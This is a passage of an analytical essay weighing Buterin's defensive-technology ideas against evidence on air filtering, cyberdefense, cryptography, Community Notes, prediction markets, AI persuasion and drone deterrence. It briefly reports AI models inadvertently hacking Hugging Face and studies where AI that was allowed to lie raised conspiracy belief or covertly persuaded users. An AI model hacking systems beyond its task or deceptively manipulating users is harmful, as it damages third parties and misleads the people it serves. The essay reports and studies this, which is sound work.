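A rough calculation shows how effective air filtering must be to end an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and the 60% who follow the routine infect nobody. The average falls to 1.2, so cleaner air has to prevent more than a sixth of the remaining infections. The central estimates from the care home trials, 8% and 9%, would not be enough, but the 25% that Hay and colleagues could not rule out would be. If each person would normally infect six others, cleaner air would have to prevent 58%, which is above both trials' ranges. The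 calculation overstates the routine's effect, because some people will spread the virus before they test positive.

The pocket tester is further off. Sun and colleagues collected air for a week at a time and analyzed it in a laboratory. In 2023, engineers at Washington University in St. Louis built a prototype that can detect the Covid virus in a room in about five minutes. But it recognizes the virus with a fragment of a llama antibody, so detecting a new virus would require a new sensor, not just the software update in Buterin's story.

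The story's AI assistant relies partly on carbon dioxide readings, which show how much breathed air has built up in a room. However, Sun and colleagues found no link between carbon dioxide levels and high exposure to viruses in classrooms. Filters and ultraviolet lamps make the readings even less useful because they remove or kill viruses without removing carbon dioxide. The assistant might therefore send its owner away from a restaurant with excellent filters and toward a drafty one where somebody nearby is coughing.

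Staying home after a positive test requires no new invention beyond a good test. But a waiter who would lose a week's wages has a strong reason to go to work, however good his test is. Sick pay might therefore do as much as the software update to bring about the ending of Buterin's story, and an employer or a government usually has to provide it.

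## Cyberdefense: evidence from incidents and verified software

Criminals attack computer systems every day, so researchers can study how defenses fail in real break-ins without having to arrange trials. Researchers can also measure how quickly organizations repair known flaws, and sometimes prove mathematically that a program cannot make a certain mistake.

In 2023, Buterin suggested his own rough measure of cyberdefense. Anyone able to hack into people's cryptocurrency wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of that money had stayed where it was for more than a decade. The size of the prize makes this a serious test, but mostly of people who know they are guarding money. Hospital staff use similar computers and have much else to worry about.

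### How the tools protect people

A sandbox is a restricted space where a program can run without reaching the rest of the computer. A photo editor installed on a computer can often read all of the user's files. The same editor running in a web browser can read only the files the user gives it, so a criminal who takes it over still has to break out of the browser to reach the user's tax returns. Buterin considers the gradual move from installed programs to browser-based ones a large gain for security.

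Hardened operating systems extend this idea to the whole device. QubesOS, a desktop operating system, lets people keep banking and casual browsing in separate virtual machines, so an infection in one doesn't spread to the other. GrapheneOS is a version of Android with stronger sandboxes and extra protection against memory errors. Buterin finds GrapheneOS very usable and QubesOS somewhat less so.

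A secure chip is a small, separate computer inside a phone that stores secret keys. The rest of the phone can use it to sign payments but cannot read the keys, so malware there cannot copy them. The malware may still trick the owner into approving the wrong payment, as the thieves did at Bybit.

Buterin also wants people to replace passwords with physical devices, and the field evidence for doing so is unusually good. In 2019, Google and two American universities reported that codes sent by text message had stopped 76% of targeted attempts to steal Google users' logins. They also reported that no one who relied only on a physical security key fell for such an attempt. The key itself checks the website's address, so it doesn't work on a copy of the login page, even a convincing one.

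Zero-knowledge proofs protect people by leaving less data to steal. A website that can confirm a visitor's citizenship without seeing her passport has no passport scans to lose. A game shows how such a proof is possible. A woman wants to convince a color-blind friend that two balls have different colors, without telling him which is red. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them alone, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million (1 ÷ 2²⁰). Twenty correct answers therefore convince him that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Practical systems replace the game with algebra and fit the proof into one short message. Thousands of people used zero-knowledge proofs in an app called Zupass to show that they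 had tickets for Devconnect, an Ethereum conference.

A blockchain protects its ledger by having many computers check every payment. Each payment needs a digital signature that only the owner's secret key can produce. A thief who hacks one of the computers gains nothing, because the others reject his false entry. But if he has the owner's key, all of them will accept his payment. Owners can also lose their keys, so some wallets offer "social recovery", which lets people chosen by the owner work together to replace a lost key.

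### What a proof about software covers

All these tools depend on software, which can have flaws. Formal verification can rule out some of these flaws. A programmer writes a specification of exactly what the program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every possible input. Testing cannot match this, because even a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, far more than any computer could try.

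The method has a good record within its limits. Xuejun Yang and colleagues, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), fed random programs to compilers, which translate code into instructions a processor can run. Every compiler they tested made mistakes. CompCert's developers had verified its central part, and the researchers found mistakes only in the unverified parts. After the developers improved those parts, tests using about six years of processor time found no more wrong translations.

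In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs, mostly where the verified code met ordinary code that didn't behave as assumed in the proof.

The specification can also be wrong. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list would also pass, because the specification does not require the list to contain the original items. Wi-Fi had a similar problem. Researchers had proved important properties of the procedure that sets up an encrypted connection, but in 2017 others found a serious attack on it. The proofs were correct, but they did not cover when a device installs its key.

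Buterin accepts these limits. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin sees AI-assisted verification as path to safer Ethereum code*, he warns that proofs may leave out some cases, specifications may contain mistakes, and hardware may leak secrets even when the software is correct. Proofs also don't cover the people who use the program.

The labor required used to be the main obstacle to verifying software. The developers of seL4, the small core of an operating system, needed about 20 person-years to design, build and verify fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI changes this because it can write the proof as well as the program. A separate checker rejects any proof with a gap, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make verification mainstream, as Willison (2025) reported.

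Someone still has to check what the AI has proved. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that machine-checked proofs depend heavily on how the theorem is worded, and that judging the wording often takes human experts. An AI that writes both the code and the specification could prove something true but useless. Hatfield-Dodds complained in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that many papers on formal verification claimed too much, though he likes the method and wants researchers to combine it with other methods.

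In May 2026, Buterin published an essay arguing, according to Bankless's summary, that AI-assisted verification would become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity. He was answering people who thought AI would find so many bugs that secure code would become impossible. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes the design he favors, in which a small verified core handles the most important functions and everything else runs in sandboxes. This is more realistic than trying to prove everything about a large program, but Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest that developers should take special care over the boundary between the core and the rest.

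### Repairs against attacks

Verification helps most with new code, but many organizations run old code and depend on patches. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders because failed attacks do attackers little harm. If 997 out of 1,000 automated attacks fail, the other three may be enough. Defenders have to test each patch and get permission to install it, because a bad one can shut down a payroll system or a hospital. Ellis also thinks defenders are using AI mainly on software that is easy to patch, while Chinese state hackers hide in forgotten routers and in systems whose makers have gone out of business.

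Ellis gives no measurements, but figures from security companies support part of his argument. Google's Mandiant studied flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch was available. The average time from patch to attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days to patch half of the flaws on the US government's list of those being exploited, and that 8% remained unpatched after a year.

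Faster patching would not have prevented every attack. Mandiant counted 138 flaws that attackers began using in 2023, and attacks on 97 of them started before a patch existed. All these figures predate the strongest current AI models, so they show that defenders were already too slow, but they don't measure how much AI has changed the speed of attacks and patching.

AI has made it much cheaper to find and repair flaws. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that ended in August 2025, seven teams' automated systems searched widely used open-source programs. The organizers had planted 70 flaws, of which the systems found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. But the teams did not have to install their repairs in a working hospital, which is the step that worries Ellis.

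Organizations have good reason to be careful about installing updates. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. An organization that installs every update immediately is safer from hackers but more exposed to its supplier's mistakes.

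Preventing a whole class of flaws avoids this dilemma. Google began writing most new Android code in programming languages that rule out common memory errors. These errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, even though much of the old code stayed in place. For new low-level code, Google chose Rust instead of C or C++. Rust automatically checks that a program follows certain rules about memory, which is a limited kind of proof. Android's results are some of the best evidence for Buterin's optimism because they come from software that billions of people use.

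The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Buterin is mainly describing what careful developers will be able to build, while Ellis is describing what most organizations have now. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies made both points in an open letter. They warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), they also described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help fix weaknesses that had built up for years. Many of the signatories sell AI or security services, so they gain if customers take the warning seriously.

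### Hugging Face and Bybit

One of the incidents behind the letter occurred in July 2026, when models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this and other recent breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI.

The break-in shows that someone other than the victim is sometimes best placed to stop an attack. OpenAI admitted in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

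The Bybit theft of February 2025 also began outside the victim's systems. Safe, the company behind the exchange's wallet software, said the thieves had broken into one of its developers' computers. From there they changed the page on which Bybit's staff approved payments.

Bybit could therefore have secured its own computers perfectly and still lost the money. A separate device that shows each payment in readable form would help, because staff could check those details against the page before approving the payment.

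### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Almost every tool on Buterin's list also depends on cryptography. Phones check a digital signature before they install an update, and blockchains check one before they accept a payment. Many of these signatures use elliptic curves, which make a calculation easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knew, impractically slow in the other. The owner picks a secret number and calculates a public one from it. Anyone can use the public number to check her signature, but a forger has to calculate the secret number from the public one.

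Nobody has proved that reversing the calculation must be slow. Cryptographers trust it because many clever people have tried to reverse it quickly and failed. Formal verification doesn't help with this, because a program can carry out a weak method perfectly.

AI is now very good at looking for weaknesses of this kind. In July 2026, researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and a new attack on a simplified version of the common cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes both attacks and says neither affects any system in use.

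The next discoveries did affect systems in use. On December 2, American security agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them about weaknesses in some of the cryptography people rely on now. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, but said that they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist future quantum computers, do not share the problem. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

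Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected outsiders' guesses about the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the National Security Agency had flagged that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, one of the most common of these curves, was "broken", which to cryptographers means that an attack is faster than the design should allow, even if it is still too slow to use. Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that their software would move away from P-256, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

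On December 6, the Ethereum Foundation announced that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system behind privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, and urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). The foundation considers Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets safe. Tornado Cash uses zero-knowledge proofs, Buterin's favorite example of defensive technology, to hide the connection between who deposits money and who withdraws it.

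A weakness in shared mathematics can defeat many defenses at once. Someone who could forge digital signatures might send a phone a false update and also empty its owner's digital wallet. Adding another tool helps little if it depends on the same mathematics.

But engineers can replace an algorithm, and they had already started. Green argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). Browsers often combine an old method with a new one when they set up an encrypted connection, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Switching cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, and the new methods might not be secure. In November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack is useless against keys of realistic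 size, but Anthropic said that its long-term confidence in that kind of mathematics had fallen.

### Who gets to know the details

Buterin warned in October that AI might weaken cryptography (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). When the agencies made their announcement in December without naming any algorithm, Buterin criticized the communications that evening, according to Mowshowitz's timeline.

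The companies have a strong case for keeping the attacks themselves secret, since criminals could use them before anyone had time to switch. They also have a good case for searching for such attacks. Blaze (2026), a cryptographer, wrote that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers", because the field improves through inconvenient discoveries.

Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify, because a company with one security engineer needs to know what to replace first. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, received a briefing, according to its chief executive, while smaller companies had to rely on social media posts. The official warnings were also hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the National Security Agency called the discoveries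 "a significant threat" on the same day it joined two other agencies in saying there was no immediate, widespread one. Soghoian fears that the resulting panic will lead to a rushed, expensive upgrade that knocks important systems offline.

The secrecy also conflicts with Buterin's second test. For now, two companies and the officials they consult know where some of the internet's defenses are weak, and everyone else has to trust their advice. That may be the safest arrangement for a few months, but it gives the companies and officials a great deal of power over people who rely on those defenses.

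### Small users and large providers

People with recent phones are fairly well defended. These phones have secure chips, run apps in sandboxes and install security fixes automatically, which gives their owners protection that only specialists had 20 years ago. But nearly all of this protection comes from Apple or Google. Even GrapheneOS, which a small nonprofit develops, has mostly run on Google's own phones because few others met its security requirements.

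Small organizations with old equipment are doing much worse. In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected violated basic legal requirements on security planning. Some still used default passwords. AI might let a small utility find its security flaws cheaply if it has access to a capable model, but someone still has to replace the old machines.

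Relying on a large provider also has a drawback, which Buterin illustrates with email. The fight against spam has left a few companies in control of email. Their filters protect users well, but they also strengthen these companies by treating messages from unfamiliar servers as suspect. Anyone who runs her own server may find that nobody receives her mail.

The response to December's discoveries shows how hard this trade-off is to avoid. When Google and Mozilla stop using P-256, people will get the change in a routine browser update that most will never notice. Nobody can update the main Tornado Cash program, because in 2020 its developers gave up the power to change it. That protects users from a developer who becomes dishonest or gives in to a government, but it also means each user has to hear the warning and withdraw their money before a thief does.

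## Information defense: evidence from platform data and experiments

When the Ethereum Foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money, a scammer could have sent a nearly identical message with a link to a fake website. Software can check who signed a warning, but not, in the same way, whether it is true. Judging its truth takes other people's knowledge, so Buterin wants something like Community Notes built into browsers, where it would cover the whole internet rather than one social network.

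A group can also be wrong, or one faction can take it over. Researchers can study how well Community Notes handles these problems because X publishes the ratings and the code. For *Request a Note* (2025), outside researchers ran the code, and their results matched X's on 99.7% of notes.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Twitter launched the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An early version approved a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful" (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022, *Birdwatch*). Under that rule, a well-organized faction could get a note approved on its own.

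Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, replaced the vote with a formula that predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is the general mean, which reflects how generous raters are overall. The rater effect, i<sub>u</sub>, is high for someone who calls almost everything helpful. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub>. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note effect, i<sub>n</sub>, measures how helpful people find the note after the formula has accounted for leniency and shared viewpoint.

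The program searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings, without labels for which side anyone is on. People who keep rating alike end up with similar viewpoints. X puts everyone on a single line with a camp on each side of zero, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains. X shows a note to the public if the note effect is at least 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

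Suppose the general mean is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. A hundred people rate each of two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the first camp | 90, all "helpful" | 50, half "helpful" and half "somewhat helpful" |
| Ratings from the second camp | 10, all "not helpful" | 50, half "helpful" and half "somewhat helpful" |
| Average rating | 0.90 | 0.75 |
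| Note's viewpoint | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note effect | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

For note A, the formula has to produce a rating of 1 in the first camp (0.3 + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>n</sub> = 1) and 0 in the second (0.3 + i<sub>n</sub> − f<sub>n</sub> = 0). Adding the equations gives a note effect, i<sub>n</sub>, of 0.2. For note B, ratings average 0.75 in both camps, so f<sub>n</sub> is 0 and the note effect is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. Under the old rule, note A would have passed with 90% "helpful" ratings and note B would have failed with 50%.

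The real program also penalizes large values, and it penalizes the note effect five times as heavily as the viewpoints. When either could account for a set of ratings, the program therefore tends to attribute them to viewpoint, which makes it harder for a note to reach the threshold.

### How much notes reduce the spread of a post

In Twitter's randomized test, people who could see the notes liked and reposted the misleading posts 25% to 34% less often than people who couldn't. This measures individual decisions and doesn't include the full effect on a post's spread, because each prevented repost also prevents the reposts that would have followed it.

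Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured the total effect of notes. They tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 on which volunteers had proposed notes. X showed a note on only 16.9% of them. For each post that showed a note, the researchers built a comparison from posts whose notes never appeared, weighted to match its reposts, likes, replies and views over time until the note appeared.

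| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The two columns differ because notes arrive late. The figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the average note appeared. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), by Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, cites evidence that a note reduces reposts by about 50% if it arrives within 12 hours, but by less than 10% if it takes about 48 hours.

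The comparison isn't perfect, since a post may have failed to get a note because it was true, and true posts might spread differently. But when Slaughter and colleagues pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier, they found no effect during that hour, as we would expect if the method works.

Nadav Borenstein and colleagues cite two studies by the same team in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025). One compared misleading posts that had a note with similar posts that didn't, and found that notes cut their spread by 61%. The other tested whether misleading posts in general got less engagement after the feature was introduced, and found no effect. Both results can be right if a note greatly reduces the spread of its post but most misleading posts get no note or get one too late.

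Notes seem to correct people without punishing them. They roughly double the odds that an author will delete a misleading post, but authors generally keep their followers, as the title of *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) indicates. This fits Buterin's preference for tools that don't require a community to agree on whom to punish.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI systems that propose notes. Human volunteers still do all the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X was showing 86% more notes a day a year later. In June 2026, one AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that X showed. When it and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

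Miller and colleagues work for the company that runs X and built the Community Writer. An independent test had less favorable results. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker entered their own AI writer and reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) that X showed 13% of its notes, compared with 18% of human notes. The two kinds had similar average helpfulness scores, but the AI was at a disadvantage because it submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings. It still had a higher success rate than 85% of individual human writers, presumably because a small number of skilled people write many of the successful human notes.

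More notes from a faster writer should help with both of the system's main weaknesses, but the Community Writer is designed to predict what raters will accept. It skips posts where a note is unlikely to succeed, filters its drafts using the results of earlier notes, and deletes a note after as few as three ratings if the early signs are bad enough. This saves the volunteers' time, but the Community Writer will also tend to drop correct notes that one camp dislikes.

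It is also unclear how AI notes affect the human writers. Of the posts that ended up with a note, 42% had only AI-written ones. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. It might also mean that volunteers are getting used to leaving the work to the AI, which would matter for subjects where it does badly. Still, only people proposed notes on 30% of the posts that ended up with one, often about fast-moving events.

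Meta, TikTok and YouTube have all introduced versions of Community Notes, but nearly all the evidence still comes from X. Meta made the most drastic change because it ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States at the same time. Borenstein and colleagues found that volunteers often rely on professional fact-checks as sources, especially for falsehoods that have circulated before. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks, volunteers may have less to cite.

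### Agreement and truth

The formula measures whether people who usually disagree both find a note helpful, not whether the note is true. The best evidence that notes rated helpful in this way are also accurate comes from a study of notes about Covid vaccines, in which medical researchers judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate. This is an excellent result on a divisive subject, but the study covered only that subject and did not measure how many accurate notes never appeared.

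A true note can easily fail to appear, because if one camp refuses to accept the fact, the note will look like note A in the example and X won't show it. Community Notes is therefore weakest on the claims that divide people most. A reader who sees no note under a post cannot tell whether nobody objected to the post or the two camps disagreed about the objection.

False notes are less likely to get through, but both camps can share a mistake, and they don't provide much of a check on an authority they both trust. In March 2020, the World Health Organization announced on Twitter that Covid was not airborne. If Birdwatch had existed then, people in both camps who trusted the organization might well have approved a note "correcting" anyone who said that the virus spread through the air.

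The single line of viewpoints mostly reflects politics, because politics divides raters most. Bitcoin maximalists come from both the left and the right, so if they all approved a note calling Ethereum a scam, the program could wrongly count this as agreement between opponents. X expects to add more dimensions as it collects more data, but has used only one so far because a more flexible model might fit noise.

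Because the program infers viewpoints from ratings, a group could also try to cheat by rating like the other side for a few weeks and then voting together for a note of its own. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X has added safeguards, including checks for groups of accounts that rate alike.

Agreement is also better evidence when people reach it independently. Suppose two people each judge notes correctly 70% of the time. If they decide separately and agree, they are right about 84% of the time (0.49 ÷ 0.58). If one copies the other, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

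X may have encouraged volunteers to match the expected verdict when they rate notes. Since September 2022, they have had to earn the right to write notes by rating other people's notes in line with the final verdict. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the smaller camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that controversial subjects attracted fewer notes than other subjects. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after the change, the correlation between shared viewpoint and a favorable rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers conclude that people in the minority began to rate strategically.

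That conclusion is plausible, but there are other explanations. Elon Musk bought Twitter within weeks of the change, and many users came or went. Experienced raters moved more than newcomers, which suggests that turnover doesn't fully explain the result. But a weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that people had become fairer to the other side's notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are consistent, even if they often disagree with the majority. Their version predicted new ratings better than X's, though this tests it against other people's ratings, not against the truth.

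### Prediction markets

A typical prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 60%. Traders don't have to agree with each other. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, and people who are confidently mistaken lose money.

Prediction markets have a good but disputed record on elections. Joyce Berg and colleagues compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five American presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. Political scientists replied that polls do at least as well once forecasters correct for known biases, such as exaggerating an early lead.

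Manipulating a prediction market is possible but can be expensive. In 2012, a single trader on Intrade lost several million dollars on bets on Mitt Romney that may have kept his price too high for weeks. Moving a price is much cheaper in a market where few people trade. Buterin considers low volume a major practical flaw of markets on all but the most prominent events, and suggests having AIs do the trading. That might produce prices for thousands of obscure questions, but the AIs would need some way of knowing more than the people reading the prices.

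Prediction markets also need someone to decide who won. They can forecast an event that everybody will recognize when it happens, but they can't settle an argument about what the words of a bet mean. In 2025, traders on Polymarket bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit by the end of June. He appeared in a black jacket and matching trousers that many journalists called a suit, but the holders of a cryptocurrency token voted that it wasn't one.

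### How persuasive AI has become

Community Notes and prediction markets were designed for a world where people did the persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI might change that. Volunteers in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who tried to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight paid hours preparing.

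The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

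The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when an AI or a person was making things up.

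When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These volunteers had agreed to a conversation of about 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another behaved normally, and some of its users had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21.

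Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Their evidence on covert persuasion is the best available, but it concerns one policy, which people may not have discussed often. A company that could move all its users by even 1 point might also decide a close election.

Campaigns have had the same trouble getting people to listen. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections. One campaign that sent chatbot messages to voters got replies from 1.7% of them. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 21 points, the average shift among all the voters contacted would have been less than 0.4 points. Tadepalli also notes that OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns described five operations,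 none of which reached much of a real audience. This evidence is weaker, because the operations investigators catch may not be the most effective ones.

### Private conversations

Community Notes offers almost no protection against a persuasive chatbot, because volunteers can only correct what they can see, and they can't see private conversations. Putting notes in the browser, as Buterin suggests, would extend them to public web pages but not to text that a chatbot writes for one person. Showing the conversation to a crowd of raters would solve this but sacrifice the user's privacy, which Buterin also wants to defend. A prediction market might give the user another estimate to compare with the chatbot's answer, but only if someone has already opened a market on the question.

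Attacks are also harder to define in a private conversation. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Persuasion gives people reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulation bypasses their judgment by deceiving them. A chatbot that changes someone's mind with 37 accurate facts has arguably helped that person. But 37 claims in a few minutes are too many to check, and false claims seem just as informative as true ones.

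Researchers have found a few defenses that work inside the conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the AI was allowed to lie, it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted it more after it had misled them. But a later correction reversed the damage, and instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

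Warning people in advance that a chatbot intends to persuade them also helps. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy questions in which this warning made the chatbot less persuasive on every question, while a simpler label made little difference.

Most of these defenses depend on whoever runs the chatbot. An honest company can instruct its model to be accurate and tell users when the model is trying to persuade them, but a propagandist won't do either. A later correction is an exception because it could come from a different AI that the user chooses. X users already do something like this when they reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the post is true. However, the users who most need a correction may be the least likely to ask for one, because they have just spent 14 minutes hearing good reasons to believe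 the first chatbot.

Costello and colleagues found one reason to expect less damage from private deception. They asked people to write a social media post after talking with the AI. People it had talked out of a conspiracy theory wrote noticeably more accurate posts, but people it had talked into one wrote much the same posts as before. If people behave this way outside an experiment, they won't spread many of the false beliefs they pick up in private conversations. The volunteers who write and rate notes will be able to see the ones that people do post in public.

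## Military deterrence

The defensive tools Buterin describes stop attacks or limit the damage. Armed forces also prevent attacks by threatening to retaliate, and this doesn't clearly fit into any of the four domains.

Conventional defense belongs to the physical domain, but Buterin focuses on infrastructure instead. He distrusts enthusiasm for weapons when it relies on one country staying good. In 2025 he made this a principle, writing that d/acc should keep people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". He also considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt them from any safety rules.

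### Punishment and denial

Deterrence means discouraging someone from attacking. Around 1960, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds. Deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that he will probably fail, as a good bicycle lock does with a thief. Deterrence by punishment persuades him that he will suffer afterward even if he succeeds, as the prospect of prison does.

An attack is worthwhile, for someone who only counts gains and losses, if

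pG > C + qL

Here *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain, *C* is the cost of trying, *q* is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and hits back, and *L* is what the attacker then loses.

Suppose success is worth $100 million, an attempt costs $1 million, and half of all attempts succeed. Without punishment, the attacker can expect to make $49 million. If a defense cuts his chance of success to 5%, he can still expect to make $4 million, and denial alone won't deter him until that chance falls below 1%. Adding a 20% chance of retaliation that would cost him $50 million turns the $4 million gain into an expected loss of $6 million, which deters him. But if the victim has only a 5% chance of identifying him, the attack is profitable again.

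Air filters and hardened phones lower *p*. Village batteries lower *G*, because an invader who hopes to freeze a country into surrender gains less by bombing its power stations. No tool in the four domains is designed to raise *L*.

### Drones over Ukraine

Russia's drone campaign shows how an attacker can afford frequent failures. *Drone Saturation*, a brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Russia often lost more than 75% of its Shahed-type attack drones but kept sending them to wear down Ukraine's air defenses. Russia could keep doing this because the drones hit targets more cheaply than missiles do. According to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, Russia spends about $350,000 for each target it hits with these drones, compared with about $1 million using its most cost-effective missile.

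If a drone costs $35,000, Russia can lose nine out of ten and still pay only a third of the missile price for each one that gets through. Ukraine would have to stop more than 96% of them to make drones the more expensive choice. These figures are rough because published estimates of the drone's cost range from $20,000 to $80,000 (Phenomenal World, 2026).

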